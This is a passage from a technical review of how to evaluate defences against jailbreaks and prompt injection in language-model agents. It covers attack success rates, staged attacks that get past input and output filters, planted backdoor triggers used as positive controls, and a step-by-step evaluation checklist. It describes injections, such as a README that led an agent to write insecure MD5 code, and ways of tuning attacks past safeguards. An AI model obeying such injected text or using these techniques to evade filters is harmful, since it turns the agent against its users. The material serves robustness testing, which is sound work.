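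The attacks that still worked resemble those that worked on GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' tests. They usually presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. On another benchmark, DTaP-Bench, 140 of 1,838 injections succeeded, and in 75 of these runs the agent also finished the user's task. In one of those 75 runs, a project's README file claimed that the tests required extra code using MD5, an insecure way of computing a short fingerprint of data, and the agent wrote that code while repairing the user's software.

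After the new training, the mean number of queries to the target in successful AgentDojo attacks also rose, from 109 to 227, and the mean cost rose from $5.92 to $34.90. These means leave out failed searches. If each failed search used its full 800 queries, the attacker made roughly 300 queries per successful attack before the training and about 8,600 after it.

Chen and colleagues also trained a separate attacker, starting from Qwen3-4B, against each defended model. Its Success@10 on the defended Qwen3.6-27B was only 1.8%, but this is weaker evidence for the defence than it looks, because the attacker trained directly on its target. The small attacker in the tests by Yin and colleagues learned almost nothing that way. Chen and colleagues' attacker might do much better if it trained on easier targets first.

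It is an open question whether the recipe would help a frontier model as much. Frontier developers already train their models against injections in other ways, so there may be less to gain. The Qwen results also come from a model with its reasoning switched off, whereas most frontier agents reason before they act. On DTaP-Bench, the defended Qwen model had an ASR of 7.6%, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The three agents ran in different software, so their order is uncertain, but open-weight models are evidently not always easier to attack.

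### Separate filters

A filter that reads only the input classifies a given text the same way whichever model it protects, so conclusions about filters are the most likely to hold when the model changes. Luo and Han chose combinations of defences by testing them on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, then tested those combinations on two newer models, using mostly new harmful requests. The figures below are the average reduction in ASR over five attacks.

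| Combination | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Input and output filters | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| Input filters, safety reminder, output filters | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% |

The two input filters wrongly rejected 1.2% of harmless prompts on both newer models, as expected, since they don't process the model's replies. The combined input and output filters rejected 8.0% on one model and 7.2% on the other.

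Both newer models are small, and none of the five attacks was adapted to the filters. Luo and Han chose the attacks because they succeeded on undefended models, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular defences. Their result shows that the filters' effect on a fixed set of attacks changes little from model to model.

Even that stability can disappear if different attacks work on different models. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of 80 crude attacks and 30% of 20 disguised ones. It would prevent 78% of successes on a weak model where all 100 attacks would otherwise work, but 30% on a frontier model where only the disguised ones would. Luo and Han give each of their five attacks equal weight on every model, so their averages would not show this kind of shift in which attacks work.

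In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) set out to attack filters, and built an open-source stand-in for the layered systems that protect frontier models. One copy of Gemma 2, a small open-weight model, checked each request, Qwen3-14B answered it, and a second copy of Gemma 2 checked the reply. They let the filters reject 15% of harmless requests, far more than most services could accept. An attack that rewords each request in 40 persuasive ways never succeeded on requests for catastrophically harmful information.

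Their staged attack worked on one component at a time. It searched for a string that gets requests past the input filter and another that gets replies past the output filter, then combined both with the persuasive rewordings. The attacker could see which component had blocked each attempt but had no access to any model's parameters. This attack succeeded on 71% of the requests. An evaluator who tried only the persuasive rewordings would have found no successful attacks.

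In a second experiment, the attacker developed the strings on different filters, built on Qwen3 with simpler instructions, then used them against the Gemma filters with an ASR of 33%. This tested transfer between filters, not between whole systems, because Qwen3-14B answered the requests in both cases and the persuasive rewordings needed no adapting. The researchers also picked the best strings by trying them on the individual Gemma filters, which a real attacker might not be able to do.

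McKenzie and colleagues report that attacks on individual components also exposed vulnerabilities in the systems around Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. The method therefore has some force against frontier deployments, but the 71% belongs to the stand-in. For an attack to succeed on such a system, three things have to happen:

P(success) = P(request passes) × P(model complies, given request passes) × P(reply passes, given model complies).

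A frontier model changes the second factor and may change the third. In the staged attack, the model has to answer the request and also repeat the string meant for the output filter. The extra task made the undefended Qwen3-14B comply less often than it did with the persuasive rewordings alone. A more capable model might do both easily, or might notice that the request is odd and refuse. The result also depends on details of the service. If the output filter reads the reply while the model is still writing it, the harmful part reaches the filter before the string does, and the version of the attack that transferred would fail.

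When a company protects a frontier model with a filter that anyone can download, an attacker can study that filter in private. The agents in *Claudini* designed attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model for classifying messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 new harmful requests, the best published method got 48% past the filter, and the agents' best method got 80% past it. The filter has this weakness whichever model it protects, although that model may still refuse the request.

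In the layered defence by Bayoumi and colleagues, the model checks its own replies, so the output check is not a separate filter in this sense and is only as good as the model's judgement. They conclude that a company should measure such a defence on the model it will use. An earlier version of their defence used a separate classifier to decide which requests needed protection. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. Those requests reached the model with no defence, so the same mistakes would have led to fewer successful attacks on a more resistant model.

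### When to repeat the test on the stronger model

One successful attack on an open-weight model refutes the claim that a defence works on every model. Tests on open-weight models can also show that a training recipe can resist a particular attack, or that particular texts get past a filter. They don't measure the attack success rate (ASR) of a frontier model with the same defence. If the defence consists of prompt instructions or extra training, the evaluator has to repeat the test whenever the model changes, because the new model may respond to the defence differently. If the defence is a separate filter, the earlier results on which texts it blocks still hold, but the evaluator has to attack the whole system again because the filter may pass texts that work on the new model.

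The software around the model can matter as much as the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 cases in which an injection had worked in their own simple agent and repeated them with the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. The injection worked again in only 22.4% of cases. Some of this drop may have occurred because the models were less able to complete tasks in the commercial agents. GPT-4o-mini completed at most 20.5% of the users' tasks there, compared with 62.6% under attack in the simple agent.

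A defence's effect can also change when it is used in different software. Ma and colleagues found that Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls, greatly reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Nguyen and colleagues adapted it to an agent that types free-form commands. Their version made no clear difference on four models and raised the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 6.5% to 27.1%. They caution that this result applies to their adaptation and not to every version of Progent.

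Even compressing a model and running it in different software can change the result. When Chen and colleagues did this with the undefended Qwen3.6-27B, compressing it to 8-bit numbers, the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed injection fell from 26.9% to 11.2%. The defended model stayed at 0%. Comparing the compressed, defended model with the original undefended model would overstate the defence's effect, so evaluators should also retest the undefended model in the same setup.

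Repeating an adaptive test on an open-weight model can be inexpensive. Chen and colleagues put the cost of a full search on all 80 AgentDojo cases at under $200, with cheap attacker and judge models. On a closed frontier model, the evaluator would also pay the developer for up to 64,000 agent runs. It therefore makes sense to refine the attack on an open-weight model first and discard the defences that add nothing there, unless they depend on abilities the model lacks. The larger budget can then go towards attacking the frontier model with and without the remaining defences.

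## How to tell a strong defence from a weak attack

When almost no attacks on a defended agent succeed, the defence may be strong, the attack may be weak, or the agent may be unable to carry out the attacker's task. Checking the agent's baseline utility helps test for the last possibility. To tell the first two apart, the evaluator has to test the attack where a weakness is known to exist.

### How much a near-zero result shows

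Suppose an evaluator thinks a defence is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a strong defence always produces a near-zero attack success rate (ASR). Let m be the attack's miss rate, the probability that it would also score near zero against a weak defence. By Bayes' rule,

P(strong | near-zero ASR) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × m) = 1 / (1 + m).

A near-zero success rate raises the probability that a defence is strong from 50% to only 59% if the attack fails to break 70% of weak defences, but to 95% if it fails to break 5% of them.

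The evaluator can estimate m with a positive control, by testing the attack on targets known to be breakable. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on defences that others have already broken, or on models built to be insecure, because it is easy to design an attack that never works. An attack that fails on 14 of 20 such targets has a miss rate of about 70%. If it breaks all 20, the miss rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper limit), which would make the probability of a strong defence 88%. This estimate also assumes that the defence under test, if weak, has much the same weaknesses as the 20 targets.

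Running more attacks helps only if they fail for different reasons. Three unrelated attacks that each fail to break a weak defence 70% of the time would all fail 34% of the time, so three near-zero success rates would raise the probability that the defence is strong to 74%. Three variants of one attack tend to fail against the same defences, so the probability would stay near 59%. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise against running many nearly identical attacks.

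### Planting a success for the attack to find

A defence can interfere with an attack in ways that older targets do not. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) therefore built their positive control from the defence itself. They altered the defended network slightly so that an adversarial example was guaranteed to exist, then checked whether the original evaluation's attack could find it.

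Their test is for image classifiers, where the attacker may change a picture only up to a fixed limit. Most of a classifier's layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns the features into a label. The test has five steps:

1. Take a picture and make randomly altered copies of it. Some are well within the limit and others are exactly at the limit.
2. Run them all through the defended network and record the features that reach the last layer.
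3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the original and the copies within the limit, and another label to the copies at the limit. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the picture.
4. Run the original attack on the altered network. The copies at the limit are permitted changes that flip the label, so an attack that finds nothing is too weak.
5. Repeat this for many pictures. The test score is the share on which the attack succeeds.

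Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to score at least 95% on their test. They also ran a random search with about as many queries as the attack, because passing a test that random guessing can also pass is no evidence that an attack is strong.

They applied the test to the evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. For one of the remaining two, the original attack found only 4% of the guaranteed successes. A programming error had let part of the network change during the attack. Correcting the error and extending the search from 20 steps to 75 gave a perfect test score. Against the real defence, the corrected attack reduced accuracy from the reported 60% to 1% or less.

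The other defence used a detector to reject suspicious pictures, and the original attack ignored it. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that took the detector into account. This attack scored 99% on the test and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Defences with a detector need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted success has to get past the detector. But the detector was tuned for the original classifier and may reject almost nothing when used with the altered one, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. In the inverted version, the attack has to find a change that the detector rejects. An attack must pass both versions before we can conclude that it takes the detector into account. The same pair of tests could be useful for the filters that protect language models.

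The difficulty of the test also needs adjusting, because if the test is too hard, even an attack that would break the real defence will fail it. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If random search then does nearly as well, the attack is probably poor.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. For one, the test was too easy, because random search succeeded on more than 75% of the pictures. In the other, the attack worked, but the evaluators had used it with the wrong labels, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes instead of causing them. The altered network makes no mistakes on unattacked pictures, so the test could not detect this error. However, improved attacks on four defences failed the test even though they broke the real defences. A low score is therefore a reason to distrust a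 near-zero ASR, but a high score does not prove that the attack would find every real weakness.

### Planted successes in language models

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) adapted the idea to language models. It tested two existing attacks, ARCA and GBDA, which search for tokens that make a chat model produce toxic text. Against Vicuna, an open-weight model with some safety training, neither succeeded more than 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers built test cases on GPT-2, an older, smaller model.

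Researchers put up to a million different token strings in front of a short piece of Wikipedia text and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", for example, the model almost always produces "Obama", but a few unusual strings in front of the name make it produce a closing bracket instead. The researchers picked a rare output of this kind, which about one string in a million would trigger, and used the attack to search for a string that triggered it. They knew such a string existed because their brute-force search had already found one.

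ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. When they could change ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%, so their low success rates on Vicuna were poor evidence that the model was robust. A month later, Zou and colleagues published GCG, which jailbroke Vicuna reliably.

These scores should also be compared with chance. If one string in a million works, a random search through 205,000 candidates, the number in one of Hofer's GCG runs, would succeed about 19% of the time.

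Brute force is impractical against a current agent, because an attack may count as successful only after several correct tool calls. An evaluator could instead train a weakness into a copy of the defended model and see whether the attack finds it or anything else that works. The weakness could be a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. One model in *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) answers malicious requests whenever a certain word is present. Another kind of backdoor needs no harmful training data. Training pairs the trigger only with harmless questions and agreeable answers, but the trigger can then also make the model agree to harmful requests.

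The trigger would have to be hard to find but not impossible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 possible five-token strings. If near misses have no effect, nothing guides the search, and even an excellent attack will fail. It would be better to plant a family of triggers, such as any message that claims to come from a particular department, and to let partial matches work some of the time. A test of TAP should use readable triggers, since TAP writes its prompts in ordinary language.

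The extra training might also weaken the model's defences in general, so that the attack succeeds without finding the trigger. To check this, the evaluator needs a second copy that has had similar training without the trigger. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) used a clean control of this kind. Its backdoored model writes insecure code when the prompt suggests that it is working with other AI agents. Audits distinguished the backdoored model from the clean one better when they were judged on whether they identified this trigger than when they were judged on whether they concluded that a hidden policy existed. An evaluator should therefore check whether an attack found the trigger as well as whether it succeeded.

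Planting a trigger requires training the model. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but for most frontier models only the developer can do it with the full system. An outsider can still test the attack on weaker models from the same developer, but an attack that works on those may still be too weak for the frontier model.

### Relabelled training pictures

A different kind of planted example tests a defence where it is weakest. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave 1% of a classifier's training pictures a wrong label before training it with a defence. They chose pictures they expected to be easy to push across the boundary between two labels. After training, they kept the pictures for which the model had learned the wrong label, and checked whether a small permitted change to each picture would make the model give the right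 one.

| Defence | ASR on ordinary pictures | Planted pictures restored to the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Madry | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 38.7% | 64.3% |

The three defences look almost equally good on ordinary pictures but differ on the planted ones. With the Madry defence, changes of half the permitted size returned 61% of the planted pictures to the right label.

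The attack always used the same method and limits, so the high rates reflect the weak points of the defences more than the strength of the attack. They also overstate the danger to ordinary pictures, because Jung and Szyller chose vulnerable cases and because restoring a label that matches the picture is probably easier than causing a mistake.

To test an attack on a language model, an evaluator could train the model to refuse a few harmless requests, such as one for a bread recipe, and then use the attack to try to make it answer. The evaluator would know that the model could answer before the training, and could easily recognise a correct reply. If the attack could not recover the recipe, its failure on harmful requests would be little evidence of a strong defence. Recovering the recipe would be only modest evidence that the attack is strong, because a refusal learned from a few examples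 may be easier to overcome than one learned from extensive safety training.

### Signs that a search has gone wrong

Planted successes show that an attack is weak but not why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lists six ways gradient-based attacks on classifiers fail, and gives a warning sign and a remedy for each.

| Problem | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
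| There is no usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | Replace the troublesome step with a smooth approximation |
| The gradient is mostly noise | The loss changes sharply after a tiny change to the picture | Average over many random variations |
| The program throws away a success | An earlier step succeeded but the final one did not | Keep the best result from the whole search |
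| The search stops too early | The loss is still falling at the end | Take more steps or larger ones |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | It works on a simplified copy but not on the real system | Include the whole defence in the search |
| The search gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the changes | Change the loss |

The four most widely used attack libraries all contained the bug that discards successful attacks. Pintor and colleagues applied the remedies to defences that others had already shown to be overrated. One defence's accuracy fell from 95% to 1%, and another's from 67% to 9%. They found no signs of a weak attack in two evaluations they considered sound.

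Pintor and colleagues also examined six more recent defences, including several from a standard ranking of robust classifiers. In all six, the attack failed on some pictures even with no limit on how much it could change them, so the published accuracies may be too high. They caution that the absence of warning signs does not prove robustness, just as passing software tests does not prove that a program has no errors.

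Most of these signs have counterparts in attacks on language models. An evaluator can check whether GCG's loss was still falling when the search ended, and whether an earlier string worked better than the final one. An attack ignores the defence if it was developed on an undefended model and then used on the defended one, or if it is a jailbreak search that gets no feedback on whether the output filter let the reply through.

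An attack without limits is harder to define for prompt injection than for image classification. An attacker on an image classifier can replace the picture with one of a different object, so the success rate should reach 100%. The closest equivalent for an injection is to let the attacker write the user's request, as AgentDojo does when it gives the agent the attacker's task openly. If the agent still does not complete the task, the evaluator should check for a refusal, a lack of ability or a scoring error before crediting the defence.

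### Checks on the attack and its settings

The easiest check on a language-model attack is to run it on the same model without the defence. If the attack rarely succeeds there, as with AgentDojo's fixed injection on GPT-5 Mini, the test can show little about the defence. Carlini and colleagues also suggest removing only the protective parts of a defence and keeping any other changes that came with it. Suppose a filter comes with a new format for tool outputs. If attacks fail with the new format but no filter, the format may be breaking them by accident, and a slightly adjusted attack might succeed.

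Small changes to an attack can greatly affect its success rate. The original GCG puts all its adjustable tokens after the request. Hofer and colleagues compared three placements for injections on Qwen3-4B in AgentDojo's office setting, using 30 adjustable tokens each time. The attack succeeded about 3% of the time with the tokens after the attacker's instruction, 8% with them before it, and 14% with half on each side. An evaluator who copied the original placement would have measured about a fifth of the success rate achieved by splitting the tokens.

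Circuit Breakers, one of the training defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, had also withstood a poorly adjusted attack in its designers' own tests. The attack alters the numerical representations of the tokens instead of the text. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to it and raised its success rate to 100% on both published models. Their result shows that the original test was too weak to support a claim of robustness against that kind of attack. It does not show what an outsider could do through a commercial service, because the attack needs white-box access.

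#### Raising the budget

Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate rises. If it does, the first search was too short. The evaluator should continue until the rate levels off, or report that it was still rising, as it was after 15 rounds in Jain and colleagues' tests. If the rate stays at zero however many steps are run, the defence may be strong or the attack may be unable to succeed, and only a positive control can distinguish the two.

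More tries also produce more successes when the attacker just repeats the same request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent plain harmful requests to open-weight models and collected 100 replies to each. A strict judge model found at least one success for 50% of the requests. A jailbreak that reached 50% with 100 tries on the same requests would have added nothing. A test of a jailbreak therefore has to give the plain request as many tries as the jailbreak.

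A fair comparison also has to use the same judge. A looser judge, which only looked for certain keywords, counted every unchanged request as a success. For attacks that translate the request into a less common language, the average attack success rate was 96.0% by keywords and 2.7% by the strict judge. This is probably because keyword judges look for standard refusal phrases and miss refusals or confused replies in other languages. When a success rate rises with the budget, someone should read a sample of the successes to check that they are real.

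#### Random search as a comparison

Carlini and colleagues recommend random search as a check on more sophisticated methods. If random search succeeds where the main attack failed, the main attack needs improving. Hofer and colleagues made a similar check by comparing two versions of GCG on Qwen3-4B. One used gradients to choose which tokens to try, and the other chose them at random. The versions were otherwise the same, so both could still keep the candidates with the lowest loss.

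The random version had an attack success rate of about 33%, compared with 25% for the version with gradients. It also broke about 67% of the test cases at least once, compared with 50%. Surrounding the instruction with random tokens without any search worked much less well than GCG. The attack's success therefore came from trying many candidates and keeping the good ones, and the gradients added little or nothing.

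With an image classifier, a result like this would suggest that a defence was hiding the gradients. Hofer and colleagues' model had no added defence, so the gradients were probably just a poor guide to which whole-token swaps would help. If GCG gains nothing from its white-box access, a low ASR is only weak evidence that a defence would withstand a better white-box attack.

#### Stronger attackers and people

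When a language model writes the attacks, the evaluator should repeat the test with a more capable attacker model and see whether the result changes, as it did when Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5. This check is more important for frontier targets, because an older attacker may be too weak relative to the target to test it properly. A trained attacker should also have succeeded against easier targets, as Yin and colleagues' best attacker had.

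Nasr and colleagues describe the testing of language-model defences as worse than the testing of image classifiers was ten years earlier. They argue that a thorough evaluation should also include human attackers, because people still find attacks that automated methods miss. Human tests are expensive and hard to repeat, so it makes sense to run them after the automated checks, on the defences that survived.

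#### Reading the failures

Evaluators can read a sample of failed runs to check whether the attack took place. In Hofer and colleagues' first version of TAP, 37% of the failed searches ended with an empty injection because the attacker model had refused to write one. An evaluator who looked only at the ASR would have credited the target with resisting these empty injections.

The evaluator should find out whether the agent read the injection, whether it tried to obey, and what stopped it. If the defence is a filter, the record should show that the filter blocked something, because an injection that the agent ignores on its own does not test the filter.

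*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) found this problem in published data on injections hidden in skills, which are add-on instructions that an agent loads. The data covered four defences, including one that asks the user for confirmation and one that blocks outgoing network traffic. A judge found no successful attacks in 130 runs of each defence. But none of the 520 records showed any sign of a defence mechanically blocking an action, and the published software had no component to enforce the rules. In 86 records, the agent used the language of the policies, which it never did in 1,342 undefended runs. The agent may therefore have refused because it recognised the attack or had read the rules.

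That kind of protection is less dependable than a real block. In the same data, an attacker who knew that the target was GPT-5.4 could choose among published injection templates. In matched undefended runs, this reduced the share in which the model pointed out the injection from 22.6% to 3.0%. Choosing a different template would not get an attacker past a properly enforced network block.

### Zero successes in a small test

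Even a good attack may fail by chance in a small test. If its true success rate is p, the probability of no successes in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, so

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 0 successes in 50 tries, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate is 5.8%. A quick approximation is 3/n, where n is the number of tries, which gives 6%. The evaluator would need about 300 tries without a success to bring the limit down to 1%. A success rate of 5.8% can still be dangerous, since an attacker with 20 independent tries would have about a 70% chance of at least one success.

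The tries also have to be independent. If the 50 tries are ten replies to each of five prompts, and the replies to any one prompt always agree, the test has only five independent tries, and the upper limit is 45%. Real replies agree only partly, so the correct limit is between 5.8% and 45%.

In Bhatti and Vaddina's study, the upper limit for 0 successes in 130 independent runs is 2.8%. But after they matched the runs by model, injection template, repetition and sandbox setting, only 10 were informative about the defences. The limit rose to 30.8%, so the data are compatible with a defence that fails nearly a third of the time. (They use a two-sided interval, which gives slightly higher limits than the formula above, such as 7.1% for 0 in 50.)

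The true figure could be higher still, because the judge may have missed successful attacks. A language model assigned all the labels, and in some runs it was labelling its own behaviour. It recorded a success rate of 26.3% for attacks on itself and 57.5% for attacks on the other four models. It may really have been safer, or its labels may have been biased in its own favour. Nobody had measured what share of real successes it missed. If it missed half, the upper limit on the true rate would roughly double.

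These limits apply only to the attack that produced the tries. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it deliberately may find it quickly.

### How developers and institutes test frontier models

Tests of frontier models now often use attacks from people who attack deployed systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, from expert red-teamers at the British and American government AI institutes, and from academic papers. Most came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 use ciphers to disguise the request and the reply. Such attacks have already worked against real safeguards, which makes them a better starting point than an old academic collection.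 But each is a fixed template, so it becomes a static attack when used on a new model. If the developer has since trained the model on those templates, a low ASR may show only that this training worked.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, publishes a test that compares a system's behaviour with and without jailbreaks and calls the difference the resilience gap. The gap measures how much harm the tested jailbreaks add, but not whether stronger attacks would add more. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) acknowledges that earlier versions made it hard to separate differences between systems from differences in how the test was run, and it introduces a complete, repeatable procedure to address this.

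Some published results include enough detail to apply the checks above. For example, Anthropic reports the ASR against Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent at one, ten and a hundred attempts, which shows that it was still rising after ten.

Gemini 2.5 Pro served as a positive control in the Gray Swan competition. The participants broke it in every scenario of the main rounds, so the scenarios in which they failed to break Claude Opus 4.5 were not impossible. But Gemini was a much easier target, so breaking it does not show that the participants were skilled enough to find every weakness in Opus.

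GPT-Red's low attack success rate against GPT-5.6 is harder to interpret because OpenAI trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on the same attack for training and testing, because a defence can overfit to it.

### An order for the checks

The following order puts quick checks first, so that the evaluator does not use a lot of compute on an attack that cannot work or a test that cannot measure anything.

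1. Define what counts as a success and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, including replies it marked as failures.
2. Give the agent the attacker's tasks openly. Set aside any that it cannot complete, and look separately at any that it refuses.
3. Run the attack on the same model without the defence. If it rarely succeeds, improve the attack or choose other cases before testing the defence.
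4. Try the attack on a similar defence that others have broken, or on a copy of the model with a planted weakness. If it fails there, a near-zero ASR against the real defence means little.
5. Adapt the attack to the defence and run it on the complete system. Check that the search was still not improving when it stopped, and compare it with a random search of the same size.
6. Raise the budget until the success rate levels off. Give the unchanged request or a plain injection the same number of tries.
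7. Repeat the test with a stronger attacker model and a different kind of attack, then with skilled people.
8. Read a sample of the failed runs and record whether the attacker refused, the agent never saw the attack, the agent ignored it, the agent tried and failed, or the defence blocked it.
9. Count the independent, informative tries and calculate the upper limit on the success rate. Report it with the undefended rate, the budget and the result of the positive control.

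An evaluator without access to a frontier model's parameters can develop the attack and run the planted test on an open-weight model, but has to repeat the other checks on the frontier model. If the developer's service does not let the evaluator switch off the defence, step 3 is impossible. The evaluator can then report how often the whole system failed, but not how much of its resistance came from the defence.
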